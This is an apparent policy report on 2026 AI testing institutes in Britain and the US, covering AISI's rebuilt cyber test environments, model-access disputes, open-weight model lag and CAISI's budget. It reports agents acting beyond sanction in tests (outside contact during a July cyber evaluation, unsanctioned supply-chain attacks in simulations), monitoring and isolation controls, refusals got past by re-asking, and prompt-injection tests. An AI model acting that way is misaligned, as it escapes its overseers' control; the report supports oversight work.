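On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three. Several of its teams had worked on them with support from the NCSC. The teams had also changed how AISI makes decisions about risk during an evaluation.

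The changes cover each other's weaknesses. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the July behaviour, but an agent can ignore instructions. Live monitoring can catch an agent that does so, though invalid reasoning like Mythos 5's may make the agent's intentions harder to judge. Network controls work whatever the agent intends, if testers set them up correctly. AISI (2026) likewise wrote in its 23 October follow-up that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

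Other governments have adopted similar advice. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026, warns testers against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limiting agents' permissions, giving them passwords that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

These measures take time and staff away from testing. At the median speed, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy produce about 185 hours of activity to monitor. People cannot watch all of that closely, so automated monitors do much of the work, and they can miss a real problem or halt a harmless run. A wrongly halted run may look like a failure by the model unless testers record why it ended.

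### Unfinished work

AISI described the October changes as the first phase of a longer effort. It had resumed "most evaluation activity", so some tests were still on hold.

In August it had also promised to search its past evaluations for similar behaviour it had missed. Its cyber tests had normally allowed open internet access, and staff found the July behaviour only after an unusual data transfer, so an agent in an earlier test could have contacted outsiders without staff noticing.

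The institute also planned an independent review with METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, and was still deciding its scope in August. The two studies published on 23 October do not replace that review, because AISI wrote one and Anthropic, the developer of Mythos 5, wrote the other.

The incident also led OpenAI to announce a review of how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and of the isolation and monitoring it expects from them. AISI needs developers to grant such requests so that it can measure the most a model can do. British testing remains voluntary, so a developer that loses confidence in AISI's security can refuse. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has not ruled out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). A law could require developers to provide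 access, but it would not make test environments safer.

### What the pause cost

About nine weeks passed between the alert on 28 July and the announcement on 1 October. AISI does not appear to have published a list of the tests it postponed, so the loss has to be estimated.

In the earlier example, five developers each release eight models a year, which comes to about seven models in nine weeks. Testing each model for hacking ability in three configurations would take 21 campaigns, which is an upper limit on the testing lost to the pause. The real loss was probably smaller, because AISI paused only its highest-risk cyber tests and may have continued with simpler ones.

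AISI's publications show a clearer gap. Between April and July 2026, AISI published results on the hacking ability of at least five models: Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3. From 4 August to 26 October, its blog carried no new hacking results. Work in other areas continued, including two studies of AI tools for biology.

At least two important models fell into that gap:

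- GLM-5.3: Z.ai released it on 14 August, in the middle of the pause. In July, AISI had found that the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones on cyber tasks had narrowed to four to seven months, from six to ten through most of 2025. A prompt test of GLM-5.3 could have shown whether it was still shrinking.
- GPT-6 Astra: on 28 September AISI reported that this model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. That was a behaviour test and did not measure the model's hacking skill. AISI published the model's Zero Energy results nine weeks later, on 1 December, and Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, covered them the next day.

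The pause may not have caused all of this delay. Zero Energy took five months to build and might not have been ready in September. That month, the White House also asked developers to withhold new models from British testers. The American broadcaster WDEZ reported that Anthropic had suspended outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks" after incidents of its own. So for part of the summer, AISI could not have run those tests even in a perfectly secure environment.

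AISI can make up some of the lost work by testing models after their release. But those tests come too late to influence the decision to release a model or to give defenders an early warning.

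## The White House request to keep new models from British testers

In September 2026, while AISI was still rebuilding its test environments, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, after British lobbying. AISI had the staff and computing power to test these models but lacked permission, which it needed from the US government as well as the companies.

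### The model AISI did not receive

The first gap in access came before the request became public. On 1 September, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has safeguards that block risky requests in areas such as biology and hacking. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic rated the pair as stronger at hacking overall than its earlier releases.

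Anthropic had already withheld a model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI that month. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called this the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Koopman (2026), in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, reported that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not received the model.

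Why it did so is less clear. Butcher wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) that the White House had prompted the restriction. That is plausible, since Anthropic mentioned coordinating with the government. But the model came out 23 days before anyone reported the request, and neither side has said when the White House made it. Ruberry wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) that Anthropic "declined to submit" the model, which sounds more like the company's own choice.

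OpenAI did give AISI access to GPT-6 Astra before releasing it on 3 September. Anthropic used another outside tester, METR, whose findings agreed with the company's view that Mythos 5.1 posed a low risk of speeding up AI research. This risk is different from hacking, and METR is not a government body with access to secret information about threats.

AISI also had a reason to want to test this model in particular. Because of incidents in cyber tests that summer, Anthropic had just raised its estimate of the risk that its models cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". One of those incidents happened in AISI's own testing, and the institute was already studying how the previous Mythos model had behaved in it.

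### From the request to the reversal

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported the request, which had come from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber policy. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

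Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the September launches as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The evidence for a second refusal is weak, because neither company confirmed whether AISI had tested any of the three models before release.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Butcher credits lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says the reversal covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies could now share models with AISI without displeasing the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), but they were not required to. In November OpenAI shared GPT-6.2 Astra with AISI, which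 tested it a few days before its release.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the loss of access at 17 days, the time between the two news reports. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was at least 40 days, counted from its launch. The practical loss was smaller than either figure suggests, because AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber tests until 1 October anyway. But it could still have used the time to test the model's biological knowledge or its behaviour.

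### The American reasons and the British worries

The senior official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that the developers are "American companies", and the official added that US policy had been to review every new frontier model first. The second was that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. A model that is good at finding security flaws can find them in American networks, so the agencies wanted time to fix them first. The policy of first review stems from an American executive order on frontier models.

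The request was also one of several US moves to restrict access to new models. In June the US had temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after the Commerce Department raised concerns that people could bypass the models' safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models.

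The security argument has some force, because AISI asks for models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and its July incident had shown that it could lose control of such a model. But AISI belongs to a close ally, and its findings could also help American defenders. The two governments were already working together on Chinese models and in July published a joint assessment of one, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The companies' nationality explains why the White House could put pressure on them, but it is not a reason to think British testing would do harm.

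The request still allowed AISI to test new models, but only after US agencies, which could leave it no time before release. Suppose a developer finishes a model two weeks before its planned release. If US agencies take ten days, AISI has four left, as many as it had with GPT-6.2 Astra. If they take the full two weeks, AISI can start only once the model is public, unless the developer delays the release.

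Ruberry also describes a broader fear among British officials that only the US government would review frontier AI. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) reported concern about a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers. If only American agencies test a model before release, British ministers have to rely on whatever those agencies choose to share. Even an accurate warning gives British hospitals and banks less time to prepare if it arrives a few weeks late.

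### Why AISI could not insist

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Developers voluntarily let it test their models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing this would take legislation. So when the White House made its request, AISI could only ask the companies not to comply.

Some reports called the White House's move an order or a ban, but most called it a request. The difference may have mattered little to the companies. The June restrictions had shown that the US government could use the law to cut off foreign users, which gave developers good reason to comply with an informal request. They also faced no legal penalty for refusing AISI access.

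The voluntary system is also hard for outsiders to check. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

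He was more open on 8 July, when he told Parliament that AISI was getting early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWEEK. He did not name xAI or Meta. Some secrecy is reasonable, since announcing a test can reveal that a release is near. But if the government never says which models AISI can test, Parliament cannot tell when a developer stops cooperating, and the public may have to rely on press reports, as it did when the Financial Times reported on Mythos 5.1.

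### The argument over a legal duty

Narayan also said on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. In August, eWEEK reported this remark as a sign that ministers had not ruled out legislation. He made it before AISI's July incident and the dispute with the White House, so he was not responding to either.

The government has since moved towards regulation, but in other areas. In October it planned to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that companies running critical infrastructure would face tighter rules on reporting AI-related security breaches. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common international safety standards. Neither plan would require developers to give AISI their models. A bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain, but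 it is a private member's bill, and few of those become law.

Supporters of a legal duty can cite the events of September as evidence that companies' goodwill is unreliable. A duty would give a company a respectable reason to turn down an informal request from its own government. It would also treat developers equally. Under the voluntary system, a company that submits its models accepts delays and the risk of embarrassing findings, while a competitor that stays away avoids both. If the law also required a public record of which models AISI had tested, Parliament could get that information without relying on leaks.

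One argument against requiring access by law is that companies may cooperate less when compelled. For the Zero Energy tests, for example, OpenAI voluntarily provided models with their cyber safeguards disabled. A law could require the same, but a company that resented it could send the minimum, answer questions slowly and let its lawyers decide what the wording covers. AISI would also become part of an enforcement system, which might make developers less willing to discuss problems with it early.

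Another difficulty is that a duty covering every frontier model could bring in more models than AISI can test. Its staff are already under strain, and Koopman reported that several had been signed off work with stress. If developers had to wait for AISI to finish, a shortage of testers would delay releases. Otherwise, the law would guarantee AISI access to models that it might not have time to test.

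Lawmakers would also have to decide exactly what developers must submit. eWEEK asks whether a duty would cover only the underlying model or also the agent built on it, with its tools, passwords and permissions. The wording could also determine whether a model like Mythos 5.1 is covered at all. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a duty triggered by a release in Britain would have missed it. A duty covering the underlying model of any product on sale in Britain could have applied to it through Fable 5.1, the version for general use.

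Even a well-written British law could not override a binding American export ban. A developer subject to both would probably obey the US government and keep the product out of Britain, which is a much smaller market. President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, so he might well see such a British law as an attack on them. The European Union has already given its AI Office a legal right to access models, so its experience could show how companies respond to legal compulsion.

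A legal duty would therefore help most against a reluctant company or an informal request like the one in September, and least in a serious dispute with the US government. Protection against informal requests is still a reason to have one, because informal pressure is the easiest kind for a government to apply. But Britain would also need to keep the companies' practical cooperation, since AISI's best tests depend on it.

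### What AISI can test without permission

Once a company releases a model to the public, AISI can use it like any other customer. It could have tested Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from 22 September without asking permission. Such tests show how well the safeguards work, but they are a poor way to measure dangerous ability. Fable 5.1, for example, will look for flaws in source code, but its filters block many other cyber requests, including some harmless ones. The developer can also suspend an account that keeps trying to get past the filters.

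These obstacles don't apply to open-weight models. In July 2026 AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two Chinese ones, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models, whose parameters the developers keep private. It estimates that the open models are 4 to 7 months behind. For each open model, AISI found the closed model with the most similar scores and counted the months between their releases.

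The comparison used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technical beginner to ones for someone with more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model through the attack ten times and averaged the number of steps completed.

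| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | level with Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| The Last Ones | level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of a full run on The Last Ones | $46 | $1.19 |

The headline estimate of the lag fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it came out, so V4-Pro's lag on that test was more than seven months. AISI treats the cyber range results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it used fewer ranges. It also says it did not try hard to get the best out of the open models, so their true lag may be shorter.

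A full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $85, enough to pay for 71 runs with V4-Pro. This difference matters to defenders because an attacker can run a cheaper, weaker model many times if it sometimes succeeds by luck. Extra attempts don't help, though, if the model always gets stuck at a step it can't do. Safeguards made little difference, because V4-Pro refused only occasionally and AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

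In July AISI could not say whether open models would also match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. A later test showed that one open model had. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which AISI published on 8 December, reports that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges. Neither model solved AISI's hardest range. Mythos 5 came out in June, and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, published the parameters of K3.1 Pro in November.

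The US barred foreigners from Mythos 5 in June, and by November anyone could download a model that hacked about as well in these tests. Restrictions on a closed model can give defenders some months to prepare, but not much more. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, they should match Mythos 5.1 between January and April 2027.

Estimates of the gap vary with the method. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI to estimate that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, is 6 to 7 months behind. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so this does not mean the gap has grown since July.

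Measuring the gap between open and closed models also requires accurate scores for the closed ones. If AISI could test only their public versions, filters and refusals would lower those scores and make the open models appear to be catching up faster than they are. This research therefore works best when American developers let AISI test more than the public versions, even though AISI can test open Chinese models without permission.

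### Relying less on early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude from the dispute that AISI should stop building its work around early access. They want it to support Britain's private AI testing industry, partly through Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software, which several other institutes already use. AISI could also help set the standards that testing firms must meet to work on critical infrastructure, and Britain's accreditation service could certify firms that meet them. The institute would need a wider mandate for this.

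Cavanaugh and Camilleri also propose that AISI do more research on neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. This work would continue even if the White House repeated its request. AISI already has skills it could use for this research, and running fewer tests before release would free staff to do it. But they warn against taking on too much, and say the institute should leave jobs such as funding research to others.

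AISI would give up a good deal in exchange. Its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, which developers can fix more easily before millions of people are using the model. Early access also helps AISI recruit people who could earn more at private companies. Private testing firms could not easily take over the work because they also need the developers' permission and have no minister to lobby the White House for them.

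The largest loss would be early warnings about models that never reach the general public. In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and found one of the biggest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and governments issued warnings in response. Anthropic had limited that model to selected organisations, as it later did with Mythos 5.1, so an institute that waited for public releases could not have tested either.

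## The American centre: many agreements, little money and no published reports

The US government has less trouble than Britain getting hold of new American models. By May 2026 its testing centre, now called CAISSI, had agreements with five leading developers to test their models before release. But it lacks staff and money. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and it has had no permanent director since July.

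The centre also publishes little of its work on American models. In June the Trump administration told it to stop publishing its model reviews, although it has since published guidance and several assessments of Chinese models.

### What the agreements allow

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They cover evaluations before a model's release, assessments afterwards and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024. A spokesperson said both partnerships were continuing on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The centre had renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the priorities of the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan,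 the administration's July 2025 strategy.

Developers frequently give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, for the same reason that OpenAI gave AISI such models for Zero Energy. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, so testers can use secret knowledge about weapons. NIST announced only that the agreements make this possible, although Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested" there.

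By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. That is a modest number for about two years of agreements, because the five developers in the earlier example release 40 models a year. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes only a handful of evaluations from that period, so most of the results never became public.

The agreements are voluntary, and nobody has to act on what the centre finds. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives an example from June, when the government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The centre appears to have tested the technology a few days earlier, but its evaluation seems to have had little influence on the decision. Senior officials and business leaders with access to the president had more influence.

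Transformer also notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that the American centre found. This is weak evidence about the quality of the centre's testing, because a developer may leave out findings from a classified test. But it suggests that a tester needs more than access to a model to be useful to the developer.

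Later in May the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website without explaining why. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that testing had continued.

### How $10 million becomes $15 million

Published figures for the centre's budget differ because some include a loan. Congress provided $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years. The centre also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Including half of the loan brings the total for each of those years to $15 million.

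The loan period ended with the 2026 fiscal year on 30 September. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gave the centre's allocation as $10 million a year.

The Associated Press put the centre's funding at about one-eighth of AISI's budget, while Transformer reported in July that AISI had almost six times as much funding as the centre. The two comparisons agree fairly well: eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million, so AISI's funding is somewhere between those amounts. Transformer also reported that AISI has more than three times as many staff as the centre.

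The American centre therefore has to be selective. It has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. But a few researchers cannot test every new model from five developers while also assessing Chinese models, writing standards and advising other agencies.

### Where the estimate of $84 million comes from

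The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated what the centre would need to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan. Its researchers sorted the tasks into four groups, worked out how many people each would take and checked the numbers against AISI and other testing organisations. They also interviewed staff at such organisations.

Most of the cost is people. IFP assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other employment costs. That gives about $350,000 per person. The four groups of tasks then cost:

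- $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards
- $13.7 million to follow developments in AI and run the evaluations
- $10.2 million to share findings, work on international standards and deal with industry
- $3.5 million to bring outside expertise into government

These add up to $52 million. The remaining $32 million covers managers and support staff, a 10% allowance for overheads, outside contracts and computing. IFP set contracts at 10% and computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads. Given the $84 million total, these rates imply about $71 million for staff and overheads, $7 million for contracts and just under $6 million for computing.

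The $5.7 million for computing would pay for many runs of some tests. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168, so the money would cover about 34,000 of them. Most of IFP's money would go on the specialists who build such tests and check the results.

IFP also priced a minimal version of the centre at $26 million. This version could run basic tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as help with weapons and hacking, and write some standards, but it would have little time to work with industry or other countries. For $84 million, the centre could test more thoroughly and more often, work closely with the intelligence agencies on foreign AI, and help set up a system through which banks and utilities warn each other about attacks that use AI.

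IFP looks too optimistic in assuming that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, leaving engineers free for other work. Zero Energy was already too easy for two models the first time AISI used it. If hard tests become too easy this quickly, the centre will have to keep paying for new ones, and $84 million may not cover everything on the list.

On the other hand, some savings are possible. IFP expects other departments to share the work on chemical, biological and nuclear tests, and it assigns few people to tests of general ability because companies already do those well. Its total would also roughly match AISI's budget, which suggests that it is realistic for an institute of this kind. Comparing the two countries' spending as a share of their government budgets is less useful, since a test doesn't cost ten times as much in a larger country. By that measure, IFP points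 out, the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain.

### The proposals in Congress

The administration has asked for more money too. Its fiscal 2027 budget request included $27 million for the centre, with $11 million for existing work and $16 million for faster testing, evaluations of Chinese models and studies of AI progress. Officials prepared the request before the April releases of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made the need look more urgent.

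In the House of Representatives, a bipartisan bill, H.R. 9363, would write the centre into law and provide $20 million a year. The science committee approved it unanimously in June. But its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July that the centre would need "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

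Obernolte had proposed an amendment for $100 million in committee but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it. Transformer's sources said the bill's figure was low because a House rule stopped lawmakers from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's $20 million ceiling. Even that sum is not guaranteed, because Congress usually has to approve spending separately from the bill that authorises it.

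IFP's rates allow a rough comparison of the proposals. Each employee costs about $454,000 once overheads, contracts and computing are included:

| Budget or proposal | Amount a year | Staff it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Annual money from Congress | $10 million | 22 |
| With half of the loan | $15 million | 33 |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | 44 |
| IFP's minimal version | $26 million | 57 |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $27 million | 59 |
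| IFP's full version | $84 million | 185 |
| Obernolte's figure | $100 million | 220 |

The staff numbers are estimates, and the centre's real costs may differ, but they show that H.R. 9363 would change little. In the earlier example of five developers, 12 to 23 light test campaigns would have to run at once throughout the year. A staff of 44 would provide two to four people for each, leaving nobody for other work. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do much the same work as now, "maybe a little bit better".

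The executive branch could also find money without waiting for Congress. IFP suggests taking it from the account of about $1.1 billion that funds NIST's laboratories. NIST's leaders can reallocate roughly 70% of that account. Raising the centre's funding from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of this flexible money away from other NIST research.

Companies and charities could also support NIST's work through a foundation, which Congress would have to create. IFP sees this as adding to public funding, not replacing it. The foundation could pay for fellowships, for example, but money from AI companies would be awkward for an office that tests their models.

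More money alone would not solve the hiring problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed at the July hearing that the centre needs more resources, and said the experts it wants could easily earn more in the private sector. He hopes to attract them for limited "tours of duty". That could work well for building tests, but if experts leave after a year or two, the centre would constantly have to train replacements.

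### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the centre appointed Collin Burns, a respected researcher formerly at Anthropic, as its director. The White House removed him after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the government over military uses of its models.

Chris Fall took over and led the centre when it signed the three agreements in May. He resigned in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, replaced him as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman was new to NIST as well. He came from Purdue University, where he was dean of engineering, and NIST had announced his confirmation only two weeks earlier, on 6 July (NIST, 2026).

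In early November Raman was still doing both jobs. An acting head can keep tests running, but is in a weaker position to negotiate with developers, argue for money or resist pressure from the White House. Burns's removal may also make recruiting harder. Many of the people best qualified to test frontier models have worked for a company that builds them, and they now know that they can lose the job because of a former employer.

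### How the centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

The centre has evaluated Chinese models despite its small budget. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American models. According to DeepSeek's own results, the model matched ones released two months earlier.

The test used nine benchmarks in five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The centre chose them in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It ran the model on rented cloud computers and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, to check that the model was working properly. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* gives the results, including these:

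| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

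V4 Pro is close to the American models in the last three rows and far behind in the first three, which DeepSeek left out of its report. One possible reason is that V4 Pro had memorised some answers to the public benchmarks. The centre keeps PortBench private, and the puzzles came from a set that only a few outsiders may have seen. But memorisation can't explain the whole gap, because V4 Pro is also far behind on the hacking challenges, which are public. Another reason is that the mathematics and science tests have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

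To combine the results, the centre used a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

If ability (θ) and difficulty (δ) are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The centre finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, giving the five areas equal weight. It then converts ability to a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten.

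V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means that its odds of solving any given task are about 14 times higher. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. Overall, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

The method has weak points. Hacking counts for a fifth of the total, but V4 Pro's hacking score of 32% was an estimate based on only some of the challenges. The centre also limited the hacking and PortBench tasks to one million "weighted" tokens each, counting some tokens more heavily than others. The ranking may still be fair, because every model had the same limit. But as in AISI's tests, a higher limit could have raised the scores.

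The centre compared the costs of V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its next evaluation of a Chinese model, CAISI also tested the model's safeguards and whether attackers could take control of it through instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks of this kind worked. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when given ten practical tasks that involved building attacks on browser software. A criminal could probably avoid refusals by not mentioning any malicious intent.

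CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, and AISI found the same with its short tasks. The two institutes used different tests, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone. Readers can check this agreement only because both institutes published their work.

### The halt to publication

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. The pause was to last while the government implemented a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order, which President Trump had signed a week earlier, sets up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The Journal linked the decision to growing national security concerns.

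The government has reasonable grounds for keeping some results secret. Criminals could use a detailed report on a model's hacking skills to choose a model and decide what to try with it. The report could also reveal which weaknesses the government knows about. But these reasons apply to particular details more than to whole reports, and American developers publish many such results themselves. AISI has also continued to publish tests of American models, including its Zero Energy results.

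The halt has been narrower than the Associated Press suggested in November, when it wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, and the centre later published work on two more Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. In October the centre and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents act outside their instructions, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced in November that the centre was seeking comments on a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps people do harmful tasks.

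The centre has not published an assessment devoted to a new American model since June. Some results for American models still appear, but only as comparisons in its reports on Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, includes a test of how far models can exploit flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available points, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%.

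Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected three weeks after the Journal's report. In a letter to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, he asked the administration to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued mainly from competitiveness, saying that public results help American researchers and companies build better models and tests, and warn businesses about security flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd supported a larger role for the National Security Agency in testing but wanted it to work with the centre.

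In August, Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, wrote to Lutnick to complain that the centre had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The centre had instructions in the AI Action Plan to study this and to publish "as appropriate". In the letter, released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Khanna also asked why the centre had lost two directors and why officials had blocked its reports.

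The published evaluations support Khanna's claim about the missing results. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* warned about censorship, and NIST's later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking scored how closely several models followed Communist Party positions. The reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no such scores. But the V4 Pro report came out on 1 May, more than a month before news of the halt, so the June instruction can't have been the original cause of the omission. The centre may have had too few staff, or different priorities.

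Khanna's letter is less reliable on the directors. It says in one place that Fall resigned and in another that the White House had reportedly ousted him. Other accounts say he resigned.

### An informal line to the White House

In November the Associated Press (AP) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre, so it is unclear which office is involved or how often staff report to it.

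Critics worry that political officials could change or play down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The danger is greatest for results that would embarrass a company with friends in the government, or help one that has fallen out with it. Anthropic has had a dispute with the government, and its competitors have an interest in how the centre rates Anthropic's models. Even if officials never changed a result, the possibility that they could would make the centre's findings harder for people outside government to trust.

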